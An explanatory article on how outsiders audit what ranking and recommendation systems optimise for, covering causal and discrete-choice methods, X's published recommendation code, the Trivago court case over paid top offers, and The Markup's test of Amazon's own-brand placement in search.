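# Auditing what ranking and recommendation systems actually optimise for

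## What it means to infer a ranking system's objective

A ranking system is software that orders items, such as search results, hotel offers or posts in a social feed, for a user. A recommendation system also selects which items appear. Users see the order but seldom learn what it is optimised for, because operators treat their ranking formulas as trade secrets. Researchers, regulators and courts therefore try to infer the objective from outside through an audit, which is a systematic study of a system's behaviour, usually by someone who did not build it.

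In the social sciences, an audit study is by definition an experiment in which the researcher changes one variable and measures the response. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that people now also use "algorithmic audit" for studies that only observe a system's output and for direct inspection of the software. How much an audit can establish about a system's objective depends a good deal on which of these methods it uses, and also on what "objective" means.

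### Four meanings of "what it optimises for"

An objective is the quantity that a system's choices serve, whether or not its designers intended it. This definition can be read in at least four ways, and a hypothetical hotel-booking site shows how much they can differ.

A hotel-booking site's announced goal, stated on its help page, is to list the best-value hotels first. However, its engineers trained the ranking model on past bookings, and the training target was to maximise the predicted chance that a visitor books something. An outsider then fits a statistical model to a few thousand result pages and finds that the weights that best describe the order favour low prices, good guest ratings and, to a surprising degree, the number of photographs on each hotel's page. Whose interests the output serves is a separate question. Large chains can afford professional photographers and pay the site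 a higher commission, so the chains gain bookings, the site earns more on each one, and some guests end up in a well-photographed hotel when a better one cost less.

Photographs acquired their weight because they happened to predict bookings; nobody at this site lied or decided to favour chains. An auditor who reports that the site "optimises for photographs" has correctly described the fitted weights but mistaken the training target, and has not yet shown that the help page misleads anyone. Real disputes tend to concern a gap between two of the four meanings. The court case over the hotel-comparison site Trivago, for example, concerned the difference between what the company advertised and what its algorithm weighed.

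Even the training target is rarely a single number. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The system first generates a set of candidates, then scores each one, often by predicted engagement (measured user activity such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time). A last step may reorder the list for another purpose, such as exposing users to a wider range of views. The operator can build a different goal into each step, and weights fitted to the final list describe the mixture of these goals.

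### Reading code and documents

Reading a system's code seems the most direct way to find its training target, but few auditors have had the chance. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed 62 audits, four of which examined code. A later review of 176 studies found one that did, and it did not concern a recommendation system.

The social network X is an exception, since it has published much of its recommendation code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the release, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision behind the finished timeline back to the data and models that produced it, leaving out code that the product no longer runs. They found that a central model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions.

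The release contains the formula for the sum but not the real weights. All 30 weights default to zero in the public code, and X sets their real values elsewhere when the system runs. A reader can learn which kinds of engagement X predicts, but not which of them it rewards. The code shows other values only as defaults, which X may have overridden. By default, for instance, a reply from an account that the viewer does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its score (0.75 for being a reply, times 0.75 for coming from outside the viewer's network).

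X's treatment of paying accounts shows how evidence from published code can weaken over time. In the 2023 releases, the code multiplied the scores of "Blue" verified authors by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run. Verification status is now one of the inputs to a ranking model that is not in the release. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 such dead ends, where running code depends on something X has not published. The repository also still contains pipelines from 2023 that nothing calls, so a less careful reader could easily report an abandoned mechanism as current.

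Even with the complete code, an auditor would still face a gap between the training target and the fitted weights. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) notes that programmers hardly ever write discrimination into a system explicitly, and that it may instead emerge from the learning process, where a code review will not find it. The booking site's preference for photographs is a harmless example, since it does not appear in any line of the code. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, add that code alone does not let an auditor assess risks that arise from how people use a platform.

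Documents are the natural evidence for the announced goal. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language. A description can be accurate and still reveal little, and a label is even weaker evidence. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which receives a message that a web address is on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the sites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

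### Collecting rankings and changing inputs

Most audits study the system's output. The simplest method is scraping, in which a script collects whatever the system displays. Scraping scales well but doesn't show how the system reacts to different users. To study this, researchers either create test accounts ("sock puppets") that imitate users with chosen traits and habits, or recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that records what they see. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (Juneja et al., 2023) describes the trade-off between the two. Test accounts give researchers the most control over the variables, but their viewing histories are much simpler than those of real people. Volunteers have real histories, but they also differ from one another in many ways that nobody has measured.

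*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) sorts the measures that auditors use into three levels from the study of causation, which help clarify what each method can establish. Associational measures describe how things vary together in the system as it stands, for example how diverse its recommendations are. Interventional measures describe what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value, written do(X = x). Counterfactual measures describe what would have happened in a past case if one thing had been different.

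One example is a user whose feed contains little except cat videos. Measuring the share of cat videos shows an association. In an intervention, the user starts engaging with dog videos, and the auditor checks whether the next recommendations change. The counterfactual question is whether the feed would be varied today if the user had responded badly to cat videos in the past. If so, the narrow feed reflects the user's own behaviour and does not show that the system took control away from the user.

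Sharma and colleagues also give a recipe for building a causal measure. The auditor chooses an intervention, then an outcome, then a rule that turns the outcome into a number. The intervention may be a change to the recommendations (with users' ratings as the outcome), to other users' data, or to the user's own behaviour (with the next recommendations as the outcome). For the booking site, one could lower a hotel's price by $20, record whether the hotel ranks first, and report the change in the probability that it does. Counterfactuals are much harder to obtain, because nobody outside a live platform can edit a user's history and recalculate the recommendations. Sharma and colleagues could do this because they ran the recommendation models themselves, on a public set of about a million film ratings.

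Scraped rankings can show associations, but most arguments about bias are about what causes them. Suppose chain hotels rank above independent ones of the same price and rating. The site may be favouring them, or it may be ranking on data the auditor lacks, such as how often each hotel cancels bookings. Harpenau and colleagues reviewed studies of content moderation and of self-preferencing (a platform's ranking of its own products above comparable products of others) and found that many of the observational studies could not make causal claims because they lacked such data. Some studies come closer to showing a cause by using a sudden change that the auditor did not make, such as a revision of the algorithm, but suitable events are uncommon.

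A bad recommendation may also be a simple error. *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues, 2015) studies how a group of users can distinguish a system that inserts unmarked advertisements from one that is still learning their tastes. Both produce poor recommendations, so average quality does not separate them. However, errors from learning are spread over many items, while hidden advertising concentrates poor recommendations in a few. The test counts, for each item, how many users received it and found it unsuitable, adds up the largest counts, and classifies the system as biased if the total passes a threshold. Neither this test nor any other based only on the system's output can detect advertising if every advertised item also suits the user who receives it, because both objectives then lead to the same recommendations.

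Randomising the inputs removes much of the ambiguity about causes. If chance alone decides which hotel has the lower price, hidden differences between hotels cannot explain, on average, why the cheaper one ranks higher. However, outsiders can control only some inputs. They can vary the behaviour of a test account, and researchers have bought advertisements to see who a platform shows them to, but they cannot set the prices on someone else's marketplace. Randomising is easier with a language model that picks products, because the auditor can write the whole product list.

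An experiment of this kind shows how a system's output responds to its input, but not what the system was trained to optimise. A $20 price cut may raise a hotel's ranking because the engineers rewarded low prices, or because they rewarded bookings and cheaper rooms get booked more often. Whether behaviour can reveal a goal even in principle is a harder question, which comes up again with the decisions of language models.

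### Revealed preference and random utility

Economists have long faced a similar problem with people, whose choices are easier to observe than their reasons. A revealed preference is inferred from actual choices, whereas a stated preference is what a person or model reports when asked. When applied to software, "preference" is a compact description of how the software's choices vary with the options, and does not imply that the software wants anything.

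The standard tool for turning choices into such a description is the random-utility model, which the economist Daniel McFadden put into usable form in 1974. It gives each option i in a choice set (the options presented together) a utility made of two parts:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

Vᵢ is the part that depends on attributes the analyst can see, usually a weighted sum such as (price weight × price) + (rating weight × rating). εᵢ is everything else, which the analyst treats as random. The chooser takes the option with the highest total, Vᵢ + εᵢ. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, contrasts McFadden's approach with earlier work in psychology, which treated choice itself as random. McFadden treated the chooser as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's incomplete information. Ranking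 systems can fit either account. Many follow fixed rules using data that outsiders lack, while others add real randomness. For example, X's code has an option to add noise to its scores.

If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option i takes a simple form, the conditional logit:

P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / [exp(μV₁) + exp(μV₂) + … + exp(μVₙ)]

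Here exp is the exponential function, n is the number of options, and μ is a scale that rises as the noise falls. The analyst estimates the weights by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. The data may come from real result pages or from a choice experiment, which randomises the attributes of options and records the choices. *mlogit* (Croissant, 2020), a guide to software for fitting these models, uses a Dutch survey with a similar layout. Each traveller chose up to 16 times between two train tickets that differed in price, travel time, number of changes and comfort.

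A ranking contains more information than a single choice. One can read it as a series of choices, with the first place filled from all the items, the second from those that remain, and so on. Some auditors instead regress the rank number directly on the items' attributes. Harpenau and colleagues report criticism that this ignores the scores the system used to make the ranking and may bias the estimates.

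### Two hotels, three systems

Suppose a system must put one of two hotels first. Hotel A has a guest rating of 4.5 and costs $120. Hotel B has a rating of 4.0 and costs $100. In system P, each dollar of price lowers V by 0.02 and each rating point raises it by 1.6, with μ set to 1. Hotel A's extra half point raises its V by 0.8 and its extra $20 lowers it by 0.4, so its V is 0.4 higher than hotel B's. With two options the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, so system P puts hotel A first about 60% of the time.

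The calculation used only the difference between the hotels' utilities, so adding 100 to both would not change the result. This is why, as Croissant puts it, the absolute value of utility is irrelevant. The table adds two more invented systems and a second test in which hotel A's price rises to $150.

| System | Weight per dollar | Weight per rating point | Dollar value of a rating point | A first at $120 | A first at $150 |
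|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.02 | 1.6 | $80 | 60% | 45% |
| Q | −0.06 | 4.8 | $80 | 77% | 35% |
| R | −0.04 | 2.4 | $60 | 60% | 31% |

Systems P and Q trade price against rating at the same rate, and neither favours either hotel when A costs $140. Q's weights on rating and price are each three times P's, which only makes its rankings more consistent. System R has a larger rating weight than P, but a rating point offsets a smaller price difference in R than in P.

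Fitted weights cannot be compared directly between systems because the data do not separate them from the scale μ. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows why. Since V is a weighted sum, μV is the same sum with every weight multiplied by μ, and the data determine only these products. A fitted rating weight of 4.8 could be a weight of 4.8 with μ at 1, or a weight of 1.6 with μ at 3, and no number of observations can distinguish the two. Analysts usually set μ to 1 by convention, so each system's fitted weights also reflect its noise. Dividing one weight by another cancels μ, so only such ratios can be compared between systems.

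Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price gives a sum of money. NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* gives this ratio as the general form of willingness to pay. For software that spends no money, "price-equivalent" is a better term, meaning the price change that would offset the effect of another attribute. *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a tutorial from the Swiss university EPFL, reaches the same result by fixing the price weight at −1 and estimating the scale, which puts the other weights directly in currency. The method needs a system that responds to price, because a price weight close to zero makes the ratio very large and unstable.

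The table also shows why an audit needs variety in its options. Systems P and R treat the $120 hotel identically and differ only at the second price. Variety matters even more for a system with no noise. The model picks at random as μ approaches zero, and as μ grows it becomes noiseless, always picking the option with the higher V. Suppose a fourth system always puts A first at $120 and B first at $150. These results show only that it values a rating point at between $40 and $100. Tests at prices between $120 and $150 would narrow the range.

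The conditional logit assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a copy of hotel A joins the list, the model predicts that system P will put each copy first 37.5% of the time and hotel B 25%, down from 40%. A chooser who regards the copies as one option would still put B first 40% of the time. This weakness matters particularly for rankings because ranking systems often break the assumption on purpose. X's code, for instance, adjusts scores so that one author does not fill the feed. McFadden and others developed models that relax the assumption, such as the nested logit, which allows the random parts of similar options to be correlated.

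### List position as an attribute

A ranking system outputs each option's position, which then becomes one more attribute of that option for whoever chooses from the list. The chooser may be a person booking a room or an AI shopping agent, which is a language model that chooses or buys products on a user's behalf.

If a chooser has system P's weights but also adds 0.4 to V for whichever hotel is at the top of the list, it picks hotel A, priced at $120, 69% of the time when A is first and 50% when A is second. This difference of 19 percentage points is the position effect, the change in an item's chance of selection that comes only from its place in the list. The top place is worth 0.4 / 0.02, or $20, which is exactly enough to cancel hotel A's advantage when the other hotel is first.

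Whether giving weight to position is a fault depends on how the list was ordered. If the order was random, the top place carries no information about the hotel, and a chooser who gives up $20 of value for it gets nothing in return. A weight on position then suggests bias. If a competent site sorted the list by quality, the top hotel is probably better in ways that its price and rating do not capture, such as cleanliness or quiet rooms, and some weight on position is reasonable. A person may also have good reason to stop reading early.

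On a live site, people choose the top items more often both because they notice them and because the site put good items there, so the data mix the two effects. Harpenau and colleagues note that random variation in rank makes it possible to separate the effect of visibility from that of the unobserved quality that rank reflects. An experimenter who shuffles the list can therefore measure how much position alone affects choice. Interpreting the result also requires knowing what people were told about the order. People who have mostly used lists with the best items at the top will still favour the top items if they are given a shuffled list without warning.

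## Trivago: what decided which hotel offer came first

Trivago collects hotel prices from booking sites such as Expedia and Booking.com. In 2018 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, sued it for misleading travellers about the offers it highlighted. Unlike most auditors, the experts for both sides had the company's data and documents about its algorithm, including source code. They still disagreed about whether an offer's price or the booking site's payment to Trivago mattered more.

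The Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), covers December 2016 to September 2019. In the first part of that period, Trivago ran television advertisements in which a presenter promised "the ideal hotel for the best price" and said the site showed all the different prices "for the exact same room". The trial judge, Justice Moshinsky, concluded that viewers would take "best price" to mean the cheapest, because the advertisements presented the offers as identical apart from price.

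A search for a city produced a list of hotels, each with several offers from different booking sites. Trivago displayed one offer at the right in large green type, with white space around it and a green "View Deal" button below. The court called this the Top Position Offer. Three more offers appeared beside it in smaller type, and a "More Deals" button opened the rest. In a listing from 1 April 2018 that the ACCC later published, Trivago highlighted an offer of $299 (all amounts are in Australian dollars) while a cheaper one was available under "More Deals". Over about 13 months, visitors clicked a Top Position Offer in 20 million sessions and an offer from the "More Deals" list in 1.4 million.

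The dispute concerned only the choice among offers for the same hotel. A separate algorithm set the order of the hotels, and the ACCC did not complain about it. The judge found that visitors would take the green offer to be either the cheapest for that hotel or better than the others in some other way. The court therefore had to consider how often the offer was neither, and why Trivago's algorithm chose it.

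### How payments entered the score

Booking sites paid Trivago a fee, called the cost per click (CPC), for each visitor who clicked through to them, whether or not the visitor booked. These fees were Trivago's main source of revenue. Each booking site bid the amount it was willing to pay per click, and Trivago did not show offers with bids below a minimum, however cheap the room.

Trivago told travellers little about what decided which offer came first. From October 2017, those who held the cursor over an information button could read that Trivago considered several factors, the last of which was the "level of compensation" from booking sites. The judge called the explanation opaque because it left out who received the money and how much the payment mattered.

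To choose the Top Position Offer, the algorithm gave every offer for a hotel a composite score and took the highest. The main inputs were the offer's price, its CPC and a number called the priority modifier, which adjusted the CPC up or down. Two further quantities follow from these:

priority CPC = CPC × priority modifier

gain = predicted click-through rate × priority CPC

The click-through rate is the share of viewers who click an offer, so the gain is related to the revenue Trivago could expect each time it showed the offer. For example, a bid of $1.50 with a modifier of 0.8 becomes a priority CPC of $1.20. If 5% of viewers are expected to click, the gain is 6 cents.

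The algorithm also used the lowest and highest price, priority CPC and gain among the hotel's offers, the hotel's position in the search results, its average past price and its past click-through rate. Parts of the algorithm remain confidential, but the experts agreed that no input described what the traveller would get for the money, such as free breakfast or free cancellation.

The priority modifier came closest to a measure of quality. It depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago had described to booking sites as a rating of how well their web pages served users. The judge did not accept this description, because neither expert could examine how Trivago calculated the score and no Trivago employee testified at the trial. He added that the quality of a web page was in any case no evidence of the quality of the hotel room.

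### Two measures of importance

The ACCC called Victor Bajanov, of the data analytics firm Quantium, as its expert on the algorithm. Trivago called David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. Both analysed Trivago's data for three dates between December 2017 and April 2018 in four Australian cities.

Bajanov first reconstructed the composite score, since he did not yet have the algorithm's weights. He found that price influenced the score most, followed by CPC. Parkes later used the real weights and confirmed that price had the larger effect. However, Bajanov argued that the analysis should explain which offer came first, rather than the score, and he compared the problem to a 100-metre race. Age may explain much of the variation in running times across a large group but little about who finishes first, because most of the group are too slow to win. Similarly, offers with no chance of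 the top position can differ widely in price, which affects their scores but not which offer comes first.

He therefore trained a gradient boosting model to predict which offer won. Such models usually combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and can be used to measure how much each input contributed to the predictions. CPC contributed by far the most, and price hardly anything. On 9 December 2017 the second-largest contribution, 21.0%, came from the highest priority CPC among the hotel's offers, which reflects how strongly rival booking sites had bid. Together with CPC and the priority modifier, it accounted for about 90% of the total that day.

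Parkes called this approach "critically flawed" as a way of measuring an input's effect. He tested how changes to the inputs affected the selection, using the algorithm itself with Trivago's weights. His technique, accumulated local effects, adds up the results of many small changes to one input. The table gives both experts' ranges over the three dates.

| Input | Relative importance in predicting the actual winners (Bajanov) | Relative importance when the inputs change (Parkes) |
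|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| CPC | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Parkes attributed the contrast to how strongly the algorithm responds to price. Booking sites that want the top position all offer nearly the same price, so CPC acts as a tiebreaker. He compared this to renting a flat in his neighbourhood in Cambridge. Nobody visits a flat that costs much more than the others, so landlords charge similar rents. An analyst who studied which flats tenants chose would conclude that natural light mattered and rent did not, even though rent matters so much that landlords cannot depart from the usual level.

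In a joint report, the two experts agreed that each method was valid for the question it addressed. Bajanov's model shows how far differences in each input explain the actual results on the three dates. Parkes's analysis shows how the results would change if an input changed. Neither expert disputed how the other had applied his method. Justice Moshinsky accepted this and saw no need to choose between them, since both answers could help him decide whether Trivago had misled people. He noted that even on Parkes's figures, CPC was the second most important factor and a very significant one.

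### Five hotels with one scoring formula

An invented example shows how both sets of figures can be right. Suppose an algorithm subtracts 1.5 points from an offer's score for each dollar of its price and adds 2 points for each cent of its bid. Suppose also that prices are typically about $200 and bids about $1. A 1% change in price then moves the score by 3 points and a 1% change in the bid moves it by 2, so price has the larger weight.

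Each of five hotels has two offers. At every hotel, offer A costs $200, offer B costs more, and the bids for the two offers differ by 20 cents.

| Hotel | Price of B | Higher bid | B's points relative to A, from price | B's points relative to A, from bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $202 | B | −3 | +40 | B, by 37 |
| 2 | $208 | B | −12 | +40 | B, by 28 |
| 3 | $202 | A | −3 | −40 | A, by 43 |
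| 4 | $214 | B | −21 | +40 | B, by 19 |
| 5 | $240 | B | −60 | +40 | A, by 20 |

The offer with the higher bid wins at four of the five hotels, and the cheaper offer wins at two. The bid therefore predicts the winner better than the price does, and it would be the more important input in a model trained on these results.

Changing the inputs gives the opposite impression. If the winning offer's price rises by $30 (15% of a typical price), the offer loses 45 points and drops out of first place at all five hotels. If its bid falls by 15 cents (15% of a typical bid), it loses 30 points and drops out of first place at only three.

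The first analysis depends on how far apart the prices are. If offer B cost $240 at every hotel, offer A would win all five contests, and the same model would attribute the wins to price even though the scoring formula had not changed. Such an importance figure therefore reflects both the algorithm and the market it ran in. This also applies to machine-learning analyses of other rankings, such as Amazon's search results.

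The second analysis also has a weakness, because its result depends on which changes the analyst treats as equal in size. Cutthe bid by 25 cents, and the winner would lose 50 points and all five results would change, making the bid look as important as the price. A conditional logit partly avoids this problem by estimating how many cents of bid offset a dollar of price, whereas both experts reported shares of a total.

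The two methods also suit different people. A booking site considering a higher price wants to know what the change would do, so it needs an answer like Parkes's. A traveller who wonders why the offer in green isn't the cheapest is asking about a choice the algorithm has already made among the offers it had. Bajanov's analysis is closer to that question, though the traveller cares only about cases where a cheaper offer lost.

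### How often a cheaper offer lost

The experts agreed on several facts about those cases that do not depend on either method. A cheaper offer than the Top Position Offer existed in 66.8% of listings. In the other 33.2%, the top offer had the lowest price. The gaps were mostly small:

| Top offer's price compared with the cheapest | Share of all listings |
|---|---|
| The same | 33.2% |
| Within 1% | 63.1% |
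| Within 5% | 79.3% |
| Within 10% | 88.7% |
| Within 20% | 97.3% |

Each row after the first includes the rows above it, so the share in each price band has to be found by subtraction. Among the listings where a cheaper offer existed, about 45% had a gap of 1% or less, which is at most $2 on a $200 room, and about 17% had a gap of more than 10%. Parkes's description of CPC as a tiebreaker fits the first group well but is hard to apply to the second. The judge doubted that "tiebreaker" was apt where the top offer cost substantially more than the cheapest.

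The experts' data included offers that Trivago had filtered out and did not record which offers visitors had seen, so the 66.8% figure is not the share of listings in which a visitor could have found a cheaper offer on the site. This made no difference to the television promise. The filter sometimes removed the cheapest offer, and the judge considered that enough on its own to make the promise misleading.

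When the top offer was not the cheapest, its CPC was higher than the cheapest offer's in 95.9% of cases. Parkes agreed that CPC best explained these choices and remarked that "it kind of has to be". A higher price counted against an offer, and the only other inputs that mattered much were CPC and the priority modifier, so a more expensive offer was unlikely to win without a higher CPC. The 95.9% figure therefore mostly reflects the algorithm's design, while the 66.8% figure shows how often that design put a more expensive offer on top.

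Price still had a clear influence. About 86.5% of top offers cost less than the average offer for the same hotel, and only 56% had the highest CPC. In about 84.5% of listings, the top offer had both a below-average price and an above-average CPC.

However, low prices also attract the clicks that earned Trivago its fees, so a large weight on price does not show that the company designed the algorithm for the traveller's benefit. The court did not have to decide what Trivago's engineers had intended, because the case concerned what the company had led travellers to expect.

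### Whether a higher bid means a better offer

According to the judge, the green display gave the impression that the first offer was either the cheapest or better in some other way. Trivago argued that when a more expensive offer came first, it often was better in some other way, and that this was because of the bids.

To support the argument, Parkes searched Trivago for one-night stays in Australian cities on three days in July and August 2019. He collected 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. For both offers in each listing, he recorded bed size, free cancellation, free Wi-Fi, free breakfast and the option of paying at the hotel. In 87% of the listings, the two offers differed in something besides price, and every statistically significant difference favoured the top offer.

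This was puzzling because the algorithm used none of these features. Parkes concluded that the information must be reaching it through CPC. A booking site knows how many of its visitors go on to book, which Trivago and travellers cannot easily see. If a better offer turns more clicks into bookings, each click is worth more to the site, so its own interest leads it to bid more.

Patrick Smith, an economist Trivago also called as a witness, reached a similar conclusion from theory. He argued that a bid should reflect the chance that a click leads to a booking, the site's margin on the booking, and the chance that the customer later returns directly to the site.

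Smith's list also points to the weakness in the argument, which is that a higher bid can come from a higher margin as well as from a better offer. Ignoring repeat visits, the most a site can pay per click without losing money is its booking rate multiplied by its margin per booking. A site that turns 3% of clicks into bookings and earns $30 on each can pay up to 90 cents. If a better offer raises the booking rate to 4%, the site can pay $1.20. But a site that converts 3% of clicks and earns $40 per booking can also pay $1.20, and its offer may be no better than the first.

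Bajanov accepted that Parkes's results were statistically significant but not the conclusion Parkes drew from them. Neither expert had seen how booking sites estimate their booking rates when they set their bids. Without that information, Bajanov said, the experts could not say definitively what role features such as free cancellation played.

The Federal Court of Australia agreed with Bajanov, and Justice Moshinsky found further gaps. Parkes had not put a value on the features, so his data could not show whether a feature such as free breakfast was worth the extra price. He had also compared the top offer only with the cheapest offer on display, which left out any that Trivago had filtered out for low bids. As for Smith, the judge accepted that a site's bid probably reflects its expected gain, but saw no reason to presume that a higher gain comes from a better offer. Smith had not tested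 the idea on data or examined the algorithm.

The judge also found it hard to see how a fee could signal quality to travellers who did not know its amount and might not know it existed. This is a good answer to the claim that advertising costs inform consumers, but it does not answer Parkes's argument that the bid signals quality to the algorithm, which does not require travellers to know about it. Parkes's argument failed for lack of evidence about how the sites set their bids.

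In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia's appeal judges noted that many top offers in Parkes's own sample were worse than the cheaper offer in at least one respect. They described Smith's evidence as purely theoretical. They also wrote that the trial judge had found the bids "certainly not a proxy" for quality, but he had said only that he was not persuaded that they were. The evidence left open whether bids carried some information about quality. Records of bids, margins and booking rates for individual offers could have tested this by showing whether sites with similar margins bid more for offers with better terms.

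### The appeal and the penalty

Justice Moshinsky ruled in January 2020 that Trivago had broken Australian consumer law. He found that the company had misled visitors about the Top Position Offer for almost three years. He also found that the higher price in red above many top offers was misleading, because it did not always refer to the same category of room. He called the cost per click (CPC), which booking sites paid Trivago, "a very significant factor" in choosing the top offer. He did not find that it was the main factor, and his ruling did not require him to.

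One part of Trivago's appeal centred on both experts' agreement that price had a larger effect than cost per click (CPC) on the composite score, whereas the ACCC had alleged that the company selected top offers "primarily" by CPC. Trivago also argued that Bajanov's gradient boosting model was irrelevant because it was a retrospective analysis of the results that did not take into account the algorithm that had produced them.

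Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia rejected these arguments in November 2020 and dismissed the appeal. They noted that the ACCC had also alleged that the algorithm gave CPC a "significant weighting", and that the evidence clearly established this. They added that the important cases were those in which the top offer was not the cheapest, and that both experts regarded CPC as the main explanation for those cases. The judges also saw no convincing reason why a court could not draw inferences about an algorithm from its results.

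That last point is encouraging for outside auditors, but the ACCC had more evidence than the results alone. Someone studying only the website could have found that more expensive offers often came first, but could not have seen the bids, which Trivago kept from the public, or established that the algorithm ignored the features of the room. If the ACCC had lacked this evidence, Trivago could have argued much more plausibly that more expensive offers came first because they were better.

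The Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), reports that visitors clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times during the period, and that 93% of those clicks were on Top Position Offers. About 57 million clicks were on top offers that were not the cheapest for the hotel.

Excluding clicks on the site's map, Trivago earned about $92 million from clicks on top offers that were not the cheapest. This was at least $53 million more than it would have earned if the same visitors had clicked the cheapest offer. Trivago received about $1.71 for each of these 54 million clicks, and would have received at most about $0.72 per click from the cheapest offers.

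The two sides estimated that travellers who booked through these offers paid about $37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about $30 million after cancellations. The judge inferred that almost everyone would have chosen the cheapest offer if they had known about it, and so treated nearly all of this as harm. Differences in quality affect this figure too, because a traveller who paid $10 more and received breakfast did not necessarily lose $10. Trivago had no data showing precisely which amenities each offer had included.

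Trivago proposed a penalty of up to $15 million and the ACCC asked for at least $90 million. Trivago argued that its benefit had been small, since a profit margin of 3.25% on the extra $53 million in revenue came to about $1.7 million. The judge replied that Trivago spent roughly three quarters of its revenue on advertising, which brought more people to the site, so most or all of the extra revenue had been a benefit. He set the penalty at $44.7 million, of which $30.6 million was for the first 17 months, when Trivago was still promising the best price in its television advertisements. He also barred Trivago for five years from presenting a Top Position Offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it was not.

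## Amazon search: testing whether own brands are favoured

Amazon sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside those of other companies, and its search engine determines which ones shoppers see first. In 2019 Amazon told the US Congress that its search results do not take into account whether it owns a brand, according to *Amazon Puts Its Own “Brands” First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021), an investigation by the US technology news site The Markup. Unlike the experts in the Trivago case, outsiders cannot check this claim against internal data, so they test it on the search results.

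The most common test is a rank regression. It compares the positions of Amazon's products and other companies' products that look the same in every way the researcher can record. A typical version is:

rank = α × Amazon brand + β × sponsored + γ × other visible features + search effect + error

"Amazon brand" equals 1 for Amazon's own products and 0 for all others. "Sponsored" works the same way for listings a seller has paid for. The other features include price, star rating, number of reviews and delivery speed. The search effect is a separate constant for each search, so the comparison is only between products that appeared for the same query. Since the top result has rank 1, a negative α means a better position. If α is −4, Amazon's products appear four places higher on average than other products in the same search with the same visible features.

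### The Markup's investigation

For *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021), reporters at The Markup ran 11,342 popular searches on 21 January 2021, without logging in, through internet addresses in Washington, D.C. They kept the 3,492 searches whose first page included a product that Amazon calls one of "our brands", a term that covers both brands it owns and brands sold only on Amazon. Amazon publishes no complete list of these products, so the reporters compiled one with 137,428 entries.

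Sponsored listings held the top spot in 59.7% of the 3,492 searches. Amazon's brands held it in 19.5%, although they made up only 5.8% of the listings. Unsponsored products from other brands held it in 20.8% and made up 76.9% of the listings. The reporters had dropped every search without an Amazon brand, so the 19.5% figure overstates how often shoppers see one in the top spot. Across all 11,342 searches, Amazon's brands held the top spot in about 6%.

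Amazon sometimes ranked its own brands above products with higher ratings and more reviews. Its Happy Belly cinnamon cereal, with four stars and 1,010 reviews, came ahead of Honey Nut Cheerios, with five stars and 11,702 reviews. In 28% of the cases where an Amazon brand came first, it had both a lower rating and fewer reviews than competing products on the page.

To compare the influence of different features, The Markup paired the first and second unsponsored products on each page and trained a random forest to predict which came first. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. For each of the 1,415 pairs, the model had seven inputs: the star rating, the number of reviews, whether the product was an Amazon brand, whether Amazon sold it, whether Amazon shipped it, whether it was among the most-clicked products for popular searches,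 and a random number as a control.

| Inputs | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| All seven | 73.2% |
| All except Amazon brand | 63.5% |
| All except number of reviews | 69.9% |
| All except star rating | 71.9% |
| All except the random number | 72.3% |
| Amazon brand only | 70.7% |

Brand clearly mattered most. Removing the random number lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points even though it contained no information, so the 1.3-point drop from removing star ratings may be little more than noise.

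The 70.7% accuracy featured in The Markup's main article is less dramatic than it sounds, because a coin toss would get half the pairs right. When both products in a pair come from other brands, ownership doesn't help to choose between them, and the model's prediction is no better than chance. Its overall accuracy is equivalent to predicting about 41% of pairs with certainty and tossing a coin for the rest. Like the feature-importance figures in the Trivago case, it also depends on which products were competing.

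The model left out price because pack sizes vary and the reporters could not calculate a price per unit. This is a serious gap because store brands are often cheaper, so some of the weight the model gave to brand may be due to price.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon did not dispute the data or the analysis. Its spokesperson, Nell Rona, wrote, "We do not favor our store brand products through search". She said that listings labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements" and not search results. The distinction matters because 83.9% of the Amazon products in the top spot had that label. The Markup counted them because the page's source code placed them in the grid of search results. The same code marked them as sponsored, although shoppers saw no "sponsored" label on them.

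Both sides could therefore be right, because a ranking formula can leave out ownership while a separate step places an Amazon product above the one the formula ranked first. The Markup's result is good evidence about what the page as a whole favoured, but much weaker evidence about the formula. Shoppers have little reason to care which step was responsible. In a survey of 1,000 US adults that The Markup commissioned, 17% expected the first unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's brands, and about half expected the best-selling, best-rated or cheapest product.

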